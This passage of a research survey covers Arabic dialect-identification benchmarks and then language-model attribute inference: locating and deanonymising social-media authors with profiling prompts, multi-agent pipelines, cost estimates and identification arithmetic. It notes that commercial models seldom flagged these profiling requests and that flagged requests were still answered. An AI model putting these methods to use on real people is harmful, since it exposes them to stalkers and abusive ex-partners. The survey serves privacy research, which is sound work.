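Arabic has the longest series of comparable tests. The Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification competition, or NADI, has run every year since 2020. Research teams train models on the same labelled data, and the organisers score the models on a hidden test set. Most Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in news, education and official writing and a local dialect in everyday life, and they mix the two on Twitter.

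For *NADI 2020*, Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected tweets from 21 countries and 100 provinces. They kept only users who had tweeted from a single province for ten months and labelled each tweet with its author's location. The ten-month rule excludes tourists, but tweets by an Egyptian who has settled in Kuwait are still labelled "Kuwait". No author appeared in both the training and the test data.

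The best system identified the correct country for 43% of the test tweets, compared with 22% for always guessing Egypt. Its macro F1 was only 0.27 because it did badly on many of the smaller countries. For provinces, the best macro F1 was about 0.06 and the best accuracy was 6.8%, compared with 1.9% for always guessing a single province. Most provinces had only around 210 training tweets.

The organisers' classifier identified about half of the tweets as standard Arabic, so many contained little or no dialect. One team checked the training data by hand and found that 15% of the tweets labelled "Iraq" were in Farsi, so a model could learn to recognise Iraq partly by detecting Farsi.

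*NADI 2021* (Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the other languages and scored standard Arabic and dialect separately, again for both countries and provinces. As a baseline, the organisers fine-tuned a multilingual BERT, which had a macro F1 for countries of 0.18 on dialect and 0.14 on standard Arabic. The gap is surprisingly small, since standard Arabic is meant to be the same everywhere. The model probably relied heavily on topics and place names in the standard Arabic posts.

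From 2022 the organisers dropped the provinces. *NADI 2022* (2022) covered 18 countries, and the best scores on its two test sets were 0.36 and 0.19, according to Keleg and Magdy (2023) in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*. In 2023 the best score was 0.87.

| Year | Test data | Countries | Macro F1 for countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Tweets in standard Arabic and dialect | 21 | 0.27 |
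| 2021 | Separate tweets in standard Arabic and dialect | 21 | 0.14 and 0.18 (organisers' baseline) |
| 2022 | Two sets of tweets | 18 | 0.36 and 0.19 |
| 2023 | Equal numbers of tweets per country | 18 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | Tweets that can have several correct countries | 9 | 0.51 |

The data also changed in 2023, so better models cannot explain the whole jump. *NADI 2023* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and colleagues, 2023) supplied 1,000 new training tweets for every country. The 2020 training set had 4,473 tweets for Egypt and only 210 for Sudan, although a macro average gives both countries equal weight. In 2023, teams could also train on tens of thousands of older examples. The organisers kept the training and test authors separate in 2020, but their description of the 2023 data mentions only a random selection of tweets, so some people may have been in both sets.

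Keleg and Magdy fine-tuned MARBERT, a BERT model pretrained on Arabic tweets, on the new 2023 training data. They then tested it on QADI, a separate collection of tweets from the same 18 countries, and it classified only 50.7% of them correctly. This was not the winning system, but the gap is wide enough that the high score of 0.87 seems a poor guide to how a model would do on new tweets.

### When several countries are correct

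Part of the difficulty is that a sentence labeled with one country may be used in several. Keleg and Magdy examined a collection in which people had translated the same sentences into their own Arabic dialects. The translation of "Where is the station?" was identical in 12 countries, from Tunisia to Oman. If a test set labels that sentence "Yemen", a model that answers "Syria" gets no credit, even though Syrians would say it the same way.

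To see how often this happens, they showed native speakers of seven dialects the QADI tweets that their model had got wrong. Each speaker judged whether the tweets the model had assigned to their country were also valid in their dialect. About two thirds of the supposed errors (325 of 490) were valid. The share was higher for Saudi Arabia (97 of 132) and lower for Sudan (5 of 12). Counting the valid tweets as correct raised the macro F1 for the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72.

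The two-thirds figure may be somewhat high. There seems to have been only one judge per dialect, and Keleg and Magdy cite earlier findings that annotators tend to label too many sentences as their own dialect. But even if a third of the judgements were too generous, more than 40% of the errors would still not be real dialect errors.

Single labels also put a ceiling on accuracy. If a sentence fits two dialects equally well and the label names only one, even a perfect model will be right half the time. Keleg and Magdy express the ceiling as

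maximum accuracy = p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + …

where p₁ is the share of sentences that fit one dialect, p₂ the share that fit two, and so on. If 60% fit one dialect and 40% fit two, the ceiling is 80%. For the tweets in their own test that the model had got right or that a speaker had checked, it comes to 86.6%. The true ceiling is probably lower, because they checked each error against only one other dialect and did not check the correct answers at all. The formula does assume that the labels are split evenly among the countries that fit. If three quarters of the ambiguous tweets came from Saudi Arabia and the rest from Qatar, a model could always answer "Saudi Arabia" and be right 75% of the time.

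What counts as an error depends on the purpose of the prediction. A dialect researcher should accept the label "Syrian" for a sentence that Syrians use, whoever wrote it. For someone trying to locate a tweet, the same label is wrong if the tweet came from Beirut, even though the text does not contain the information needed to tell. Developers can handle this by returning several countries with their probabilities. Forcing a single answer is riskier, especially when officials treat dialect as evidence of origin, as in some asylum cases.

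In *NADI 2024*, Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues (2024) redesigned the competition around this problem. Three native speakers from each of ten countries judged the same 1,120 tweets, and a system now had to name every country where a tweet would be valid. The test set covered only nine countries because the labels for Jordan were not ready in time. The development set covered eight countries, and of its 120 tweets, 84 were valid in at least two countries and only 23 in exactly one.

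The best of three teams reached a macro F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.45 for the organisers' best baseline and 0.37 for random answers. The drop from 0.87 does not mean that models got worse, because finding every suitable country is a different task. Teams also had to train mostly on older data with only one label per tweet. The winners extracted dialect vocabulary from the training data and used it to add the missing labels.

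The new judgements also provided a check on the geotags. Of the 75 dialect tweets from Egypt, 71 were valid in Egyptian Arabic. Of the 75 from Tunisia, only 37 were valid in Tunisian Arabic, while 39 were valid in Algerian Arabic. Some users may have been migrants, and some judges may have been strict. Either way, a model trained on such labels learns from many tweets labelled Tunisian that Tunisians do not recognise as their dialect. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) has since extended this dataset.

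NADI switched from text to speech in 2025, so its 2024 scores are the most recent for written posts. Models for speech are also less accurate on new data, although speech should be easier to place because a recording preserves pronunciation that spelling shows only partly. In the 2026 edition, the organisers' baseline was right for 81% of recordings similar to its training data but only 29% of newly collected ones from six countries. Sullivan and colleagues report that the best entry reached 56%.

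Another way to reduce ambiguity is to test only on posts that contain visible dialect. The Italian competition GeoLingIt did this in 2023. It used tweets from DiatopIt, the collection that leaves out standard Italian, and asked teams to predict the region or the coordinates. Such a test measures how well a model can use dialect, but it will overstate accuracy for ordinary Italian posts, many of which contain no dialect.

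### What remains without place names

A model can do well on a dialect test by learning place names. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues found that 52 of the 66 tweets mentioning Lebanon in the NADI 2021 data had the label "Lebanon". A model trained on these tweets may treat the country's name as a feature of Lebanese dialect.

Wong measured how much classifiers of English-language Reddit posts depend on such names. The classifiers had to tell which of six forums a text came from. One group of forums covered six countries where most people speak English (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States), a second covered India, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines and South Africa, and a third covered six cities in New Zealand. Wong used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that works from word counts, and tested them on equal numbers of texts from each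 forum.

Wong then masked the place names, using software that recognises the names of countries, cities and physical locations. For the New Zealand cities this missed many local names, so Wong added a list of 161,796 streets, towns and districts. The scores are macro F1, and random guessing would give about 0.17:

| Forums | Type of text | Names left in | Names masked | Names masked with the New Zealand list |
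|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six countries | Posts | 0.75 | 0.60 | – |
| First six countries | Comments | 0.72 | 0.64 | – |
| Second six countries | Posts | 0.87 | 0.75 | – |
| Second six countries | Comments | 0.83 | 0.76 | – |
| New Zealand cities | Posts | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| New Zealand cities | Comments | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

With most place names masked, the classifiers could still tell the countries apart fairly well. For cities, they kept little of their accuracy on posts and somewhat more on comments. The second group of countries was easier to tell apart than the first, both before and after masking, perhaps because people there mix more words from other languages, such as Tagalog or Malay, into their English.

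The masked scores reflect local names and topics as well as any differences in dialect. Some local names remained even after masking with the long list. Among the strongest remaining clues were "wcc" for Wellington City Council, "tron" for Hamilton, and "hsfy", a first-year health science course in Dunedin. Other clues were local topics, such as "quake" and "rebuild" for Christchurch, where an earthquake destroyed much of the centre in 2011. Dunedin is a university town, and its clues included "student", "hall" and "flat". These words don't show how people in Dunedin speak, and Wong concluded that the classifiers were not meaningful models of dialect.

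The masking step also removed some dialect evidence. Wong's software deleted very common words along with the place names, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. "Learnt" and "learned" both become "learn", which erases a difference between British and American usage. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy. A transformer given whole sentences with only the names masked might keep more of the evidence, but Wong did not test one on this task.

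The texts were also longer than most social media posts. Wong reports excluding those with fewer than 500 words, but may have meant 500 characters, or about 90 words. The thesis also gives the average length of some post titles as 60 words, which would hardly fit within Reddit's 300-character limit. Either way, accuracy would probably be lower for a typical short comment, since the classifiers did better on longer comments, with or without place names.

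The model for the Reddit collection ISAAC similarly depended on names. Its accuracy for American states fell by more than a third without them, even though it also used metadata.

Some ordinary words help show where a writer is from. New Zealanders call hiking "tramping", and in comments on the main New Zealand forum, "tramping" made up 47% of the uses of the two words. The share was below 5% on the forums for the other five countries in the first group. The word can therefore help to tell a New Zealander from an Australian, but not someone in Auckland from someone in Dunedin, because people go tramping in both cities.

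## Using a general-purpose language model instead

A classifier can learn that "tramping" points to New Zealand only if its training posts show the connection. The pretraining data of general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, usually includes such words, along with many facts about the places where people use them. Someone can therefore try to locate an author without training a classifier, by pasting the author's posts into the model and asking where the author lives. This is zero-shot prediction, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. Privacy researchers call it attribute inference, which means deducing a personal fact the author did not state.

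A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 can read several pages of posts together, far more text than BERT can, and combine clues from posts written months apart. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of regions, so it may answer with a suburb or a whole country.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt that several later tests reuse. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert investigator playing a guessing game, gives it a person's comments with their dates, and asks it to reason step by step and then make three guesses at where that person currently lives.

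### How the clues in one post add up

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) includes an example post that never names a city or country. The writer complains about traffic at the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, and paying 28 for "karak and snacks". The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening ceremony of the Asian Games.

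Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer, so the author probably lives in a place where people time their day by it. Karak, a milky spiced tea, is especially popular in the Gulf states. The price has no currency, but 28 units of the local currency would be more than $70 in Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman, which is far too much for tea and snacks. In Qatar, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, it would be between $7 and $8. The Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, the capital of Qatar, which makes Doha the best guess. Sharjah, in the Emirates, also has industrial areas with that name, so it remains possible.

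The memory of the 2010 Asian Games is a clue to the author's age but not to location, because those Games were in Guangzhou. A careless reader could confuse them with the 2006 Games, which Doha hosted. Makhlouf and colleagues use the memory only to infer age. They also infer that the author is male, because they associate roadside karak stops with men. This inference is closer to a stereotype than a clue, and a model's explanation can mix the two.

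A classifier could learn the link between "karak" and the Gulf from labelled posts, but it would be much less likely to learn to compare prices in unnamed currencies.

A model that reasons this way can still mistake a city linked to a post for the place where its author lives. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks, applies the same prompt to a football fan's comment. The fan supports the Italian club with a wolf and twins on its badge and misses Totti and De Rossi. These clues identify AS Roma, so a model will probably answer "Rome". But Roma has supporters in many countries, and this one writes "mate" and envies the atmosphere at Anfield, Liverpool's stadium, so the fan may live elsewhere.

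### GPT-4 on real Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit accounts with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They kept only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something personal, including many for cities and countries.

The "true" answers are careful guesses by the researchers, who read each account's comments and recorded what they could about eight attributes, including location. They rated their certainty and the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. They could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, whereas GPT-4 saw only the comments and their dates. A second person labelled about a quarter of the data, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 answers about which both were fairly certain. This agreement makes the labels more credible, although the same clue could have misled both people.

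GPT-4's first guess was correct for about 200 (86.2%) of the 232 locations that the labellers were at least fairly certain about. A guess that named only the state when the label was a city did not count as correct. Across all eight attributes, GPT-4 scored 85.5%, compared with 66% for the largest Llama 2 model and 51% for the smallest.

The researchers then ran the comments through a Microsoft Azure tool that detects names of places, people, organisations and events, as well as dates and numbers, and replaced everything it found with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell to about 55%. They break down the effect by difficulty only for five attributes combined (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income):

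| Difficulty for a human | Original comments | After anonymisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (almost stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 (needs reasoning) | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Accuracy on the original comments did not fall steadily from level to level. Locating a level 4 comment often required an obscure fact, such as where people sell a certain local drink, and GPT-4 could supply many of these facts. The drop at level 5 is weak evidence, because the level 5 percentages are consistent with only 13 answers. Anonymisation changed the result for just one of them.

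The tool reduced accuracy most in the easiest cases, where it could delete the location itself. It could not remove clues other than names. One synthetic comment describes waiting at a nasty intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane, and GPT-4 recognised this as typical of Melbourne. The tool also left in slang. Another synthetic comment uses *kaypoh* ("nosy") and ends a sentence with *leh*, both typical of Singapore. Removing such clues means rewriting the post, which is a different kind of defence.

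### Teams of agents and newer models

A language model given a single prompt has to handle jokes, contradictions and hundreds of irrelevant comments all at once. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divided the work among four copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. In their system, AutoProfiler, one agent plans the next step and another collects posts in batches of ten. A third extracts personal facts, with the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for each. The fourth merges these with earlier findings and tries to resolve contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left.

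Du and colleagues tested it on SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote while playing 300 invented people. Its creators removed explicit clues and left subtler ones, such as dialect and cultural references. Accuracy on location was:

| Model | Single prompt | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3 | 71.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 66.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2 | 76.9% | 86.8% |
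| Llama 3 | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 89.7% |

Splitting up the work improved every model's results, though Llama 3's only slightly. The advantage may depend on the model and the scoring. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on SynthPAI with GPT-4o and counted a correct but coarser location as a success. Across all eight attributes, the single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler scored 88.3%.

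They also tried both methods on long histories from 208 real Reddit users, with an average of 450 comments each, but predicted only age and sex. AutoProfiler finished for 144 users and mostly failed on those with the longest histories. The single prompt failed for seven, whose comments did not fit in the model's input. For the users on whom every method worked, the single prompt was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. As models become able to read longer texts, elaborate systems of agents may add little.

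Makhlouf and colleagues studied why some models are better at this than others. They tested ten open models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 525 synthetic examples published by Staab and colleagues. Larger models generally did better within the same family, but Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 14 billion. Models pretrained on more text also tended to do better, as did models that accept longer inputs. The comparison cannot isolate the cause in either case, because the models pretrained on more text were newer and differed in other ways too, and the examples were too short to need longer inputs.

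This study's results call for caution because they combine location with other attributes, and because Gemma 4, one of the models tested, also graded free-text answers such as locations. Still, the experiment ran on ordinary data-centre graphics cards, and a person with such hardware can use open models privately, without sending requests to an AI company.

Companies' safeguards have not been much of an obstacle either. Du and colleagues report that GPT-4 and GPT-5 flagged none of AutoProfiler's requests as unsafe. Gemini 1.5 flagged the most, at 8.4%, and users could still get answers to flagged requests.

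GPT-5.2 is the newest model with a published result on this kind of task. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested what it could infer about people from their chatbot conversations. About two thirds of its answers on current residence received high scores, a lower share than for many other attributes. Chatbot conversations differ from social media posts, so this does not show that GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-4. Developers have since released stronger models, and the scores above probably understate what the best models can now do.

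### Choosing between training and prompting

In two direct comparisons on location tasks, fine-tuned models did better than prompted general-purpose models. On British wildlife tweets, a fine-tuned RoBERTa was more accurate than GPT-4o. In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion weights beat GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o at turning written descriptions of places into coordinates. Both fine-tuned models had been trained on many examples of the same kind of text they were tested on. Neither comparison involved combining clues from many posts by one person, where prompting should have the greatest advantage.

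Prompting a general-purpose model has sometimes identified other attributes more accurately than specialised systems. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the gender of 1,900 authors from 100 English-language tweets each, and it was right for 90.2%. The best specialised system in a 2018 competition had reached 82.2%, though on different authors. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that lightweight trained classifiers often beat naive guessing at predicting attributes such as country of origin from Reddit comments, depending on the topic.

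Training a classifier requires thousands of labelled posts, but the finished classifier can process each new post very cheaply. Prompting a general-purpose model needs no preparation, but there is a charge for every author. Staab and colleagues paid about $20 to profile all 520 accounts in under half an hour, or roughly 4 cents each, whereas labelling them by hand had taken 112 hours. AutoProfiler cost $0.59 per Twitter user at June 2024 prices. At those rates, profiling a million people would cost about $40,000 with the single prompt and $590,000 with AutoProfiler, though prices have fallen since. A stalker interested in one person would pay less than a dollar with either method. A trained classifier is still more practical for mapping every post about a flood.

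Language coverage is harder to judge. Developers can train a classifier for any language in which they have enough labelled posts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Geolocate Linguistic Variations in Social Media Posts* (Savarro, Zago and Zoia, 2024) does this for Italian. A prompted model can take a post in almost any language, but the accuracy figures come almost entirely from English. Du and colleagues included celebrities and students who write in various languages in their Twitter data, but did not break down the results by language. Llama's trouble finding Japanese place names in travel writing is one reason to doubt that the English scores apply to other languages.

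Developers can check a classifier's calibration from its probabilities. Prompted models can also state their confidence, but AutoProfiler gave 98% of its guesses about Reddit users a confidence score of 4 or 5. The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 guesses and judged every one with those scores correct, but they had no independent record of the users' lives, so they could only judge whether a guess fitted the posts. Scores of 1 and 2 were so rare that the sample would have contained only about two, too few to show whether low confidence means low accuracy. On SynthPAI, where the correct answers are known, accuracy generally rose with confidence. Trained models can be badly calibrated too, as Lutsai and Lampert's apparently was.

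Prompted models also give reasons for their answers, which a classifier does not do by itself. These reasons can look convincing even when they had little to do with the answer. Khan and colleagues built a system that links each guess to specific posts, so that a person can check it. For the correct guesses, they asked GPT-4o whether the cited posts supported the guess. GPT-4o judged that 88% of the citations did on SynthPAI, but only 69% on the real Reddit histories.

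Human judges were more generous. Two people assessed 100 sets of posts without knowing which ones the system had cited and which had been picked at random from the same user. They accepted 85% of the cited sets, but also 33% of the random ones. People evidently find support for a guess in posts that have little to do with it. An investigator who reads a fluent explanation of why someone must live in Leeds should therefore read the cited posts and consider whether they would suggest Leeds to someone who had not seen the answer.

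### Why the scores do not compare

GPT-4's 86% is far above most text-only results for trained models, but the tests had little in common:

| Test | How the posts were chosen | Text per prediction | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutsai and Lampert, tweets alone | Geotagged tweets worldwide | One tweet | Within 161 km | 49% |
| Stillman and Kruspe | Posts in city forums | One post | The right one of 57 cities | F1 of 0.50 |
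| Han and colleagues, English | Users with geotagged tweets | All of a user's geotagged tweets | The right one of 3,709 cities | 17% |
| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 | Comments in revealing forums, if a person could infer the location | 11 comments on average | The place the labellers named, such as a city or a country | 86% |
| Du and colleagues, GPT-4 with AutoProfiler | Comments written for invented profiles | 26 short comments on average | The location in the profile | 88% |

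The choice of posts probably matters most. A geotagged tweet that says only "good morning" is included in Lutsai and Lampert's test and counts against the model. In Staab and colleagues' data, an account with only such comments would have no location label, so it could not lower GPT-4's score.

More text also gives a model more chances to find a clue. In Du and colleagues' study of Reddit users, AutoProfiler found an average of 28 personal attributes for users with fewer than 300 comments and 99 for those with more than 800. The size of the region matters too. Singapore is both a country and a city, so a model that recognises *leh* as Singaporean has identified both, while one that recognises Canadian spelling still has to choose between cities such as Vancouver and Toronto.

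Staab and colleagues also report their location score without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), which is about released datasets rather than posts, describes an attack that seemed to beat guessing by 22%. The advantage fell to 3% against a better baseline, built from people who were not in the data.

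A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same accounts, using home locations known from another source, and would convert every answer to coordinates. It would also count the accounts that neither model could locate.

### Do the tests overstate the risk to ordinary users?

These scores may exaggerate what a model could learn about most people, who do not write hundreds of comments in forums about their city. Even with comments from such revealing forums, Staab and colleagues' labellers were fairly certain of a location for only 232 of the 520 accounts. GPT-4 matched them on about 200, which is 38% of all the accounts. It may have placed some of the others correctly, but nobody knows where those people lived. The prompt also requires three guesses for every author, so a model may produce a plausible city for someone whose comments reveal nothing.

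Other tests used even more selective samples. Du and colleagues chose the 250 most active Reddit users in their pool, who averaged 857 posts and comments in five months, and acknowledge that this group does not represent Reddit as a whole. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, created 50 synthetic users based on Rednote and Instagram accounts that were rich in clues about their owners. They designed their test to compare methods rather than estimate how common such leaks are, and it includes images and IP regions as well as text.

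Real accounts also contain far more irrelevant material than these tests do, a problem that *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) raises for profiling in general. Du and colleagues tried to simulate this by replacing 10% of each synthetic person's comments with someone else's, and accuracy fell only slightly. But that is mild noise compared with Khan and colleagues' real histories, in which the posts cited as evidence for a person's age or sex typically made up only about 3% of the total.

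Those same histories also provide the best evidence against the objection. Although they contained many irrelevant comments and the researchers had removed direct statements of the answer, a language model given a single prompt got age or sex right for more than 90% of the users. This does not show that a model would do as well on location, which is harder to guess than sex. The users had also chosen to display their age or sex on Reddit, so they may be unusually open about themselves.

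Du and colleagues reply that an attack does not have to work on typical users to be a threat, because if it exposes even a small group, those people have lost their privacy. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, add that researchers have neglected the problem. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that less than 8% dealt with attribute inference or two other threats they consider urgent.

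The objection and the reply are compatible. An average score for heavy users is a poor estimate of the risk to someone who posts twice a year, but a person who writes daily about the same tram stop could still be at high risk even if the average for all users were low. Researchers still need a test on randomly chosen accounts whose owners have confirmed where they live, with the results broken down by how much each person posts. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that real-world datasets for this research are scarce, partly because publishing one would expose the people in it.

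## Judging how far a location guess exposes a person

A model's guess of "Leeds" tells a stranger very little about the author of a post. A violent ex-partner who already knows the author's name and face may need nothing else. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so its test score cannot settle how much it exposes. Anyone judging the risk has to ask five further questions:

1. Who is looking, and how much time and money will they spend?
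2. What do they already know about the author?
3. How small is the area, and how often is a guess of that size right?
4. How many of the author's posts can they read?
5. What could they do with the answer?

Suppose a nurse complains about understaffing from a pseudonymous account, and a model places the account in a city of 100,000 people with one hospital.

| Who is looking | What they already know | What the city tells them |
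|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Nothing | The author is one of 100,000 people |
| The hospital's manager | The names and shifts of 900 employees | The author is probably on the staff list |
| An ex-partner whom the nurse has fled | The nurse's name, face and job, and that the account is the nurse's | Which hospital the nurse works at |

The stranger can do almost nothing with the location guess. The manager still has to find one employee among 900, but a post about a lift that broke down on a particular night could be enough to identify that person. The ex-partner only has to wait outside the hospital to find them.

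### Counting the candidates

A primer by the digital rights group EFF measures how far a fact narrows the search in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates. If p is the share of people for whom a fact is true, learning it supplies

bits = −log₂ p

Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, because 2^33 is roughly 8.6 billion. A country of 10 million people holds one person in 800, so knowing the country provides 9.6 bits. A city of 100,000 holds one in 80,000, so knowing the city provides 16.3 bits. That is about half of what a searcher needs, and it leaves 100,000 candidates.

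Other facts narrow the list quickly. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often infer a person's age and occupation from the same comments as their location. The shares in this example are invented but realistic:

| Fact about the author | Share of the remaining people | Bits | Left if the city is known | Left if only the country is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | – | 16.3 (city) or 9.6 (country) | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
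| Aged 34 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 1,250 | 125,000 |
| Nurse | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Man | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 2 or 3 | 250 |

Each share has to be calculated from the people still on the list. Nurses might make up only 1% of the whole population but a larger share of 34-year-olds, because children and pensioners don't work as nurses. Using 1% here would leave 12 or 13 nurses instead of 25. EFF gives the example of a birthday and a star sign, where someone who knows the birthday learns nothing from the star sign.

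The last row also depends on the nurse's gender. Learning that the nurse is a woman would add only 0.15 bits and leave 22 or 23 candidates, so revealing gender exposes a male nurse far more than a female one.

Real populations roughly follow this arithmetic. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that an American's ZIP code, sex and date of birth together carry 29.7 bits of information, slightly more than it takes to single out one person in the United States. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found from 1990 census data that these three facts were enough to identify 87% of Americans. The rest shared all three with someone else, because people are not spread evenly across ZIP codes and birthdays.

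ITIF's *33 bits nonsense* (2011), a sceptical reply to arguments of this kind, calls the basic idea simple and "not in dispute". In practice, though, a searcher needs a list to narrow down, and few people outside a hospital or a licensing body can look up all the 34-year-old nurses in a city.

The calculation also assumes that the guess is right. Suppose a model gives the city a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over everyone in the world. The searcher's uncertainty then falls by about 7 bits instead of 16. A searcher who treats the city as certain will search among the wrong 100,000 people half the time.

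More posts can leave an observer less certain. Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) point out, in work on anonymous messaging, that uncertainty falls on average as information comes in but can rise in a particular case. For example, several posts containing *safi* from the invented author of the post about line 13 might leave an observer 90% sure of Casablanca, with the other 10% on Paris. A complaint about the Paris metro could then move the odds to 50:50, raising the uncertainty from about 0.5 bits to 1 bit even though the observer knows more.

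### How weak clues add up

Most posts favour one place only slightly. If a post contains a word that people in Leeds use twice as often as people in Bristol, the post favours Leeds by 2 to 1. An observer can combine independent posts by multiplying their ratios, so ten such posts favour Leeds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If the two cities were equally likely at first, the probability that the user is in Leeds rises from 50% to 99.9%.

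The starting odds can cancel out the evidence in a person's posts. If the choice is between a village of 9,000 people and a city of 9 million, the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the city. Ten posts that each favour the village by 2 to 1 only bring the odds to about even.

Posts by one author are also not independent. Ten posts about Leeds United are closer to one clue than to ten, because a fan who writes one is likely to write the others. In a simple statistical model, the evidence from each post follows a bell curve and every pair of posts has the same correlation ρ. If each of n posts is worth one bit by itself, together they are worth

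bits = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between posts | Odds after 10 posts | Odds after 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1,024 to 1 | About 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 38 to 1 | 577 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 1 (the same clue each time) | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the odds cannot exceed 32 to 1, however much the author writes. Variety therefore matters as much as volume. Someone who mentions the weather, a bus route, a bakery and a council election reveals more about their location than someone who posts a hundred times about one club.

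Correlated clues can also all point to the wrong place. An author who grew up in Casablanca may still write *safi* decades after moving to Paris. A classifier that multiplies the evidence from each post, as naive Bayes does, assigns Morocco a higher probability with every post that contains the word.

### From single posts to a home location

BERT cannot process hundreds of posts at once, so developers who want a user's home location often have the model predict a location for each post and then combine the predictions. The easiest way is a majority vote, which picks the place predicted most often. Lutsai and Lampert (2023) report in *Predicting the Geolocation of Tweets Using BERT-Based Models Trained on Customized Data* that an earlier team tried this on Indonesian tweets, using profile metadata as well as text, and got the home location wrong for 42% of users.

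Lutsai and Lampert averaged probabilities instead. Their model turns each tweet into several hills of probability on a map. To combine a user's tweets, the program collects the peaks of all these hills, adds a coarse grid of points 10 degrees apart, and works out the average height of the user's maps at every point:

score(c) = (1/S) · Σ_s p_s(c)

S is the number of tweets, and p_s(c) is the probability density at point c predicted from tweet s. The predicted home is the point with the highest score.

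Averaging the guesses from a person's tweets gives a more cautious estimate than multiplying them. If ten tweets each favour Leeds over Bristol by 2 to 1, the average also favours Leeds by 2 to 1. Averaging improves accuracy because wrong guesses tend to scatter over the map, while right ones cluster in one place. One confident wrong guess, perhaps from a tweet about a holiday in Crete, can't rule out the true home, as it could if the program multiplied.

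The results below are for tweet text alone, with about 70 to 80 tweets per user:

| | United States, single tweets | United States, users | Worldwide, single tweets | Worldwide, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 161 km | 41% | 78% | 61% | 74% |
| Median error | 599 km | 15 km | 50 km | 31 km |

The fall in the American median error from 599 km to 15 km overstates the gain, because the median drops sharply once more than half of the predictions land in the right area. The share of predictions within 161 km, which nearly doubled, is a better guide. The worldwide improvement was smaller.

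These figures need some caution. The final version of the paper omits them and reports only that locating users was more accurate than locating tweets. It also gives a median error of 136 km for its best model on single tweets worldwide, without profiles, which is much higher than the 50 km here. The test data differed, which may explain the gap. A user's "true" home was the place where they had geotagged most often, which could be the office for a commuter who tweets at lunch. The method also failed on GeoText, a small collection of American tweets from 2010.

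A general-purpose language model can combine posts without a formula, but repetition can also skew its guess if it counts ten mentions of one club as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Matching accounts to people

A location guess becomes much more serious if someone can connect the account to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make that connection.

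Some of their tests used an agent, a language model that can search the web by itself. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal websites. Given only the summary, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others. It therefore identified 67% of the people (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

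The agent did less well on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Lermen and colleagues also tested it on people who really were anonymous, using interviews in which 33 scientists had described their research to an AI interviewer. The agent appeared to identify nine of them, but the researchers had to judge those matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

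Larger tests used a fixed procedure with four steps:

- Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and lists what they reveal, such as job, hobbies and opinions.
- Search: a second model turns each list into a vector, and the program finds the 15 or 100 candidates with the most similar vectors.
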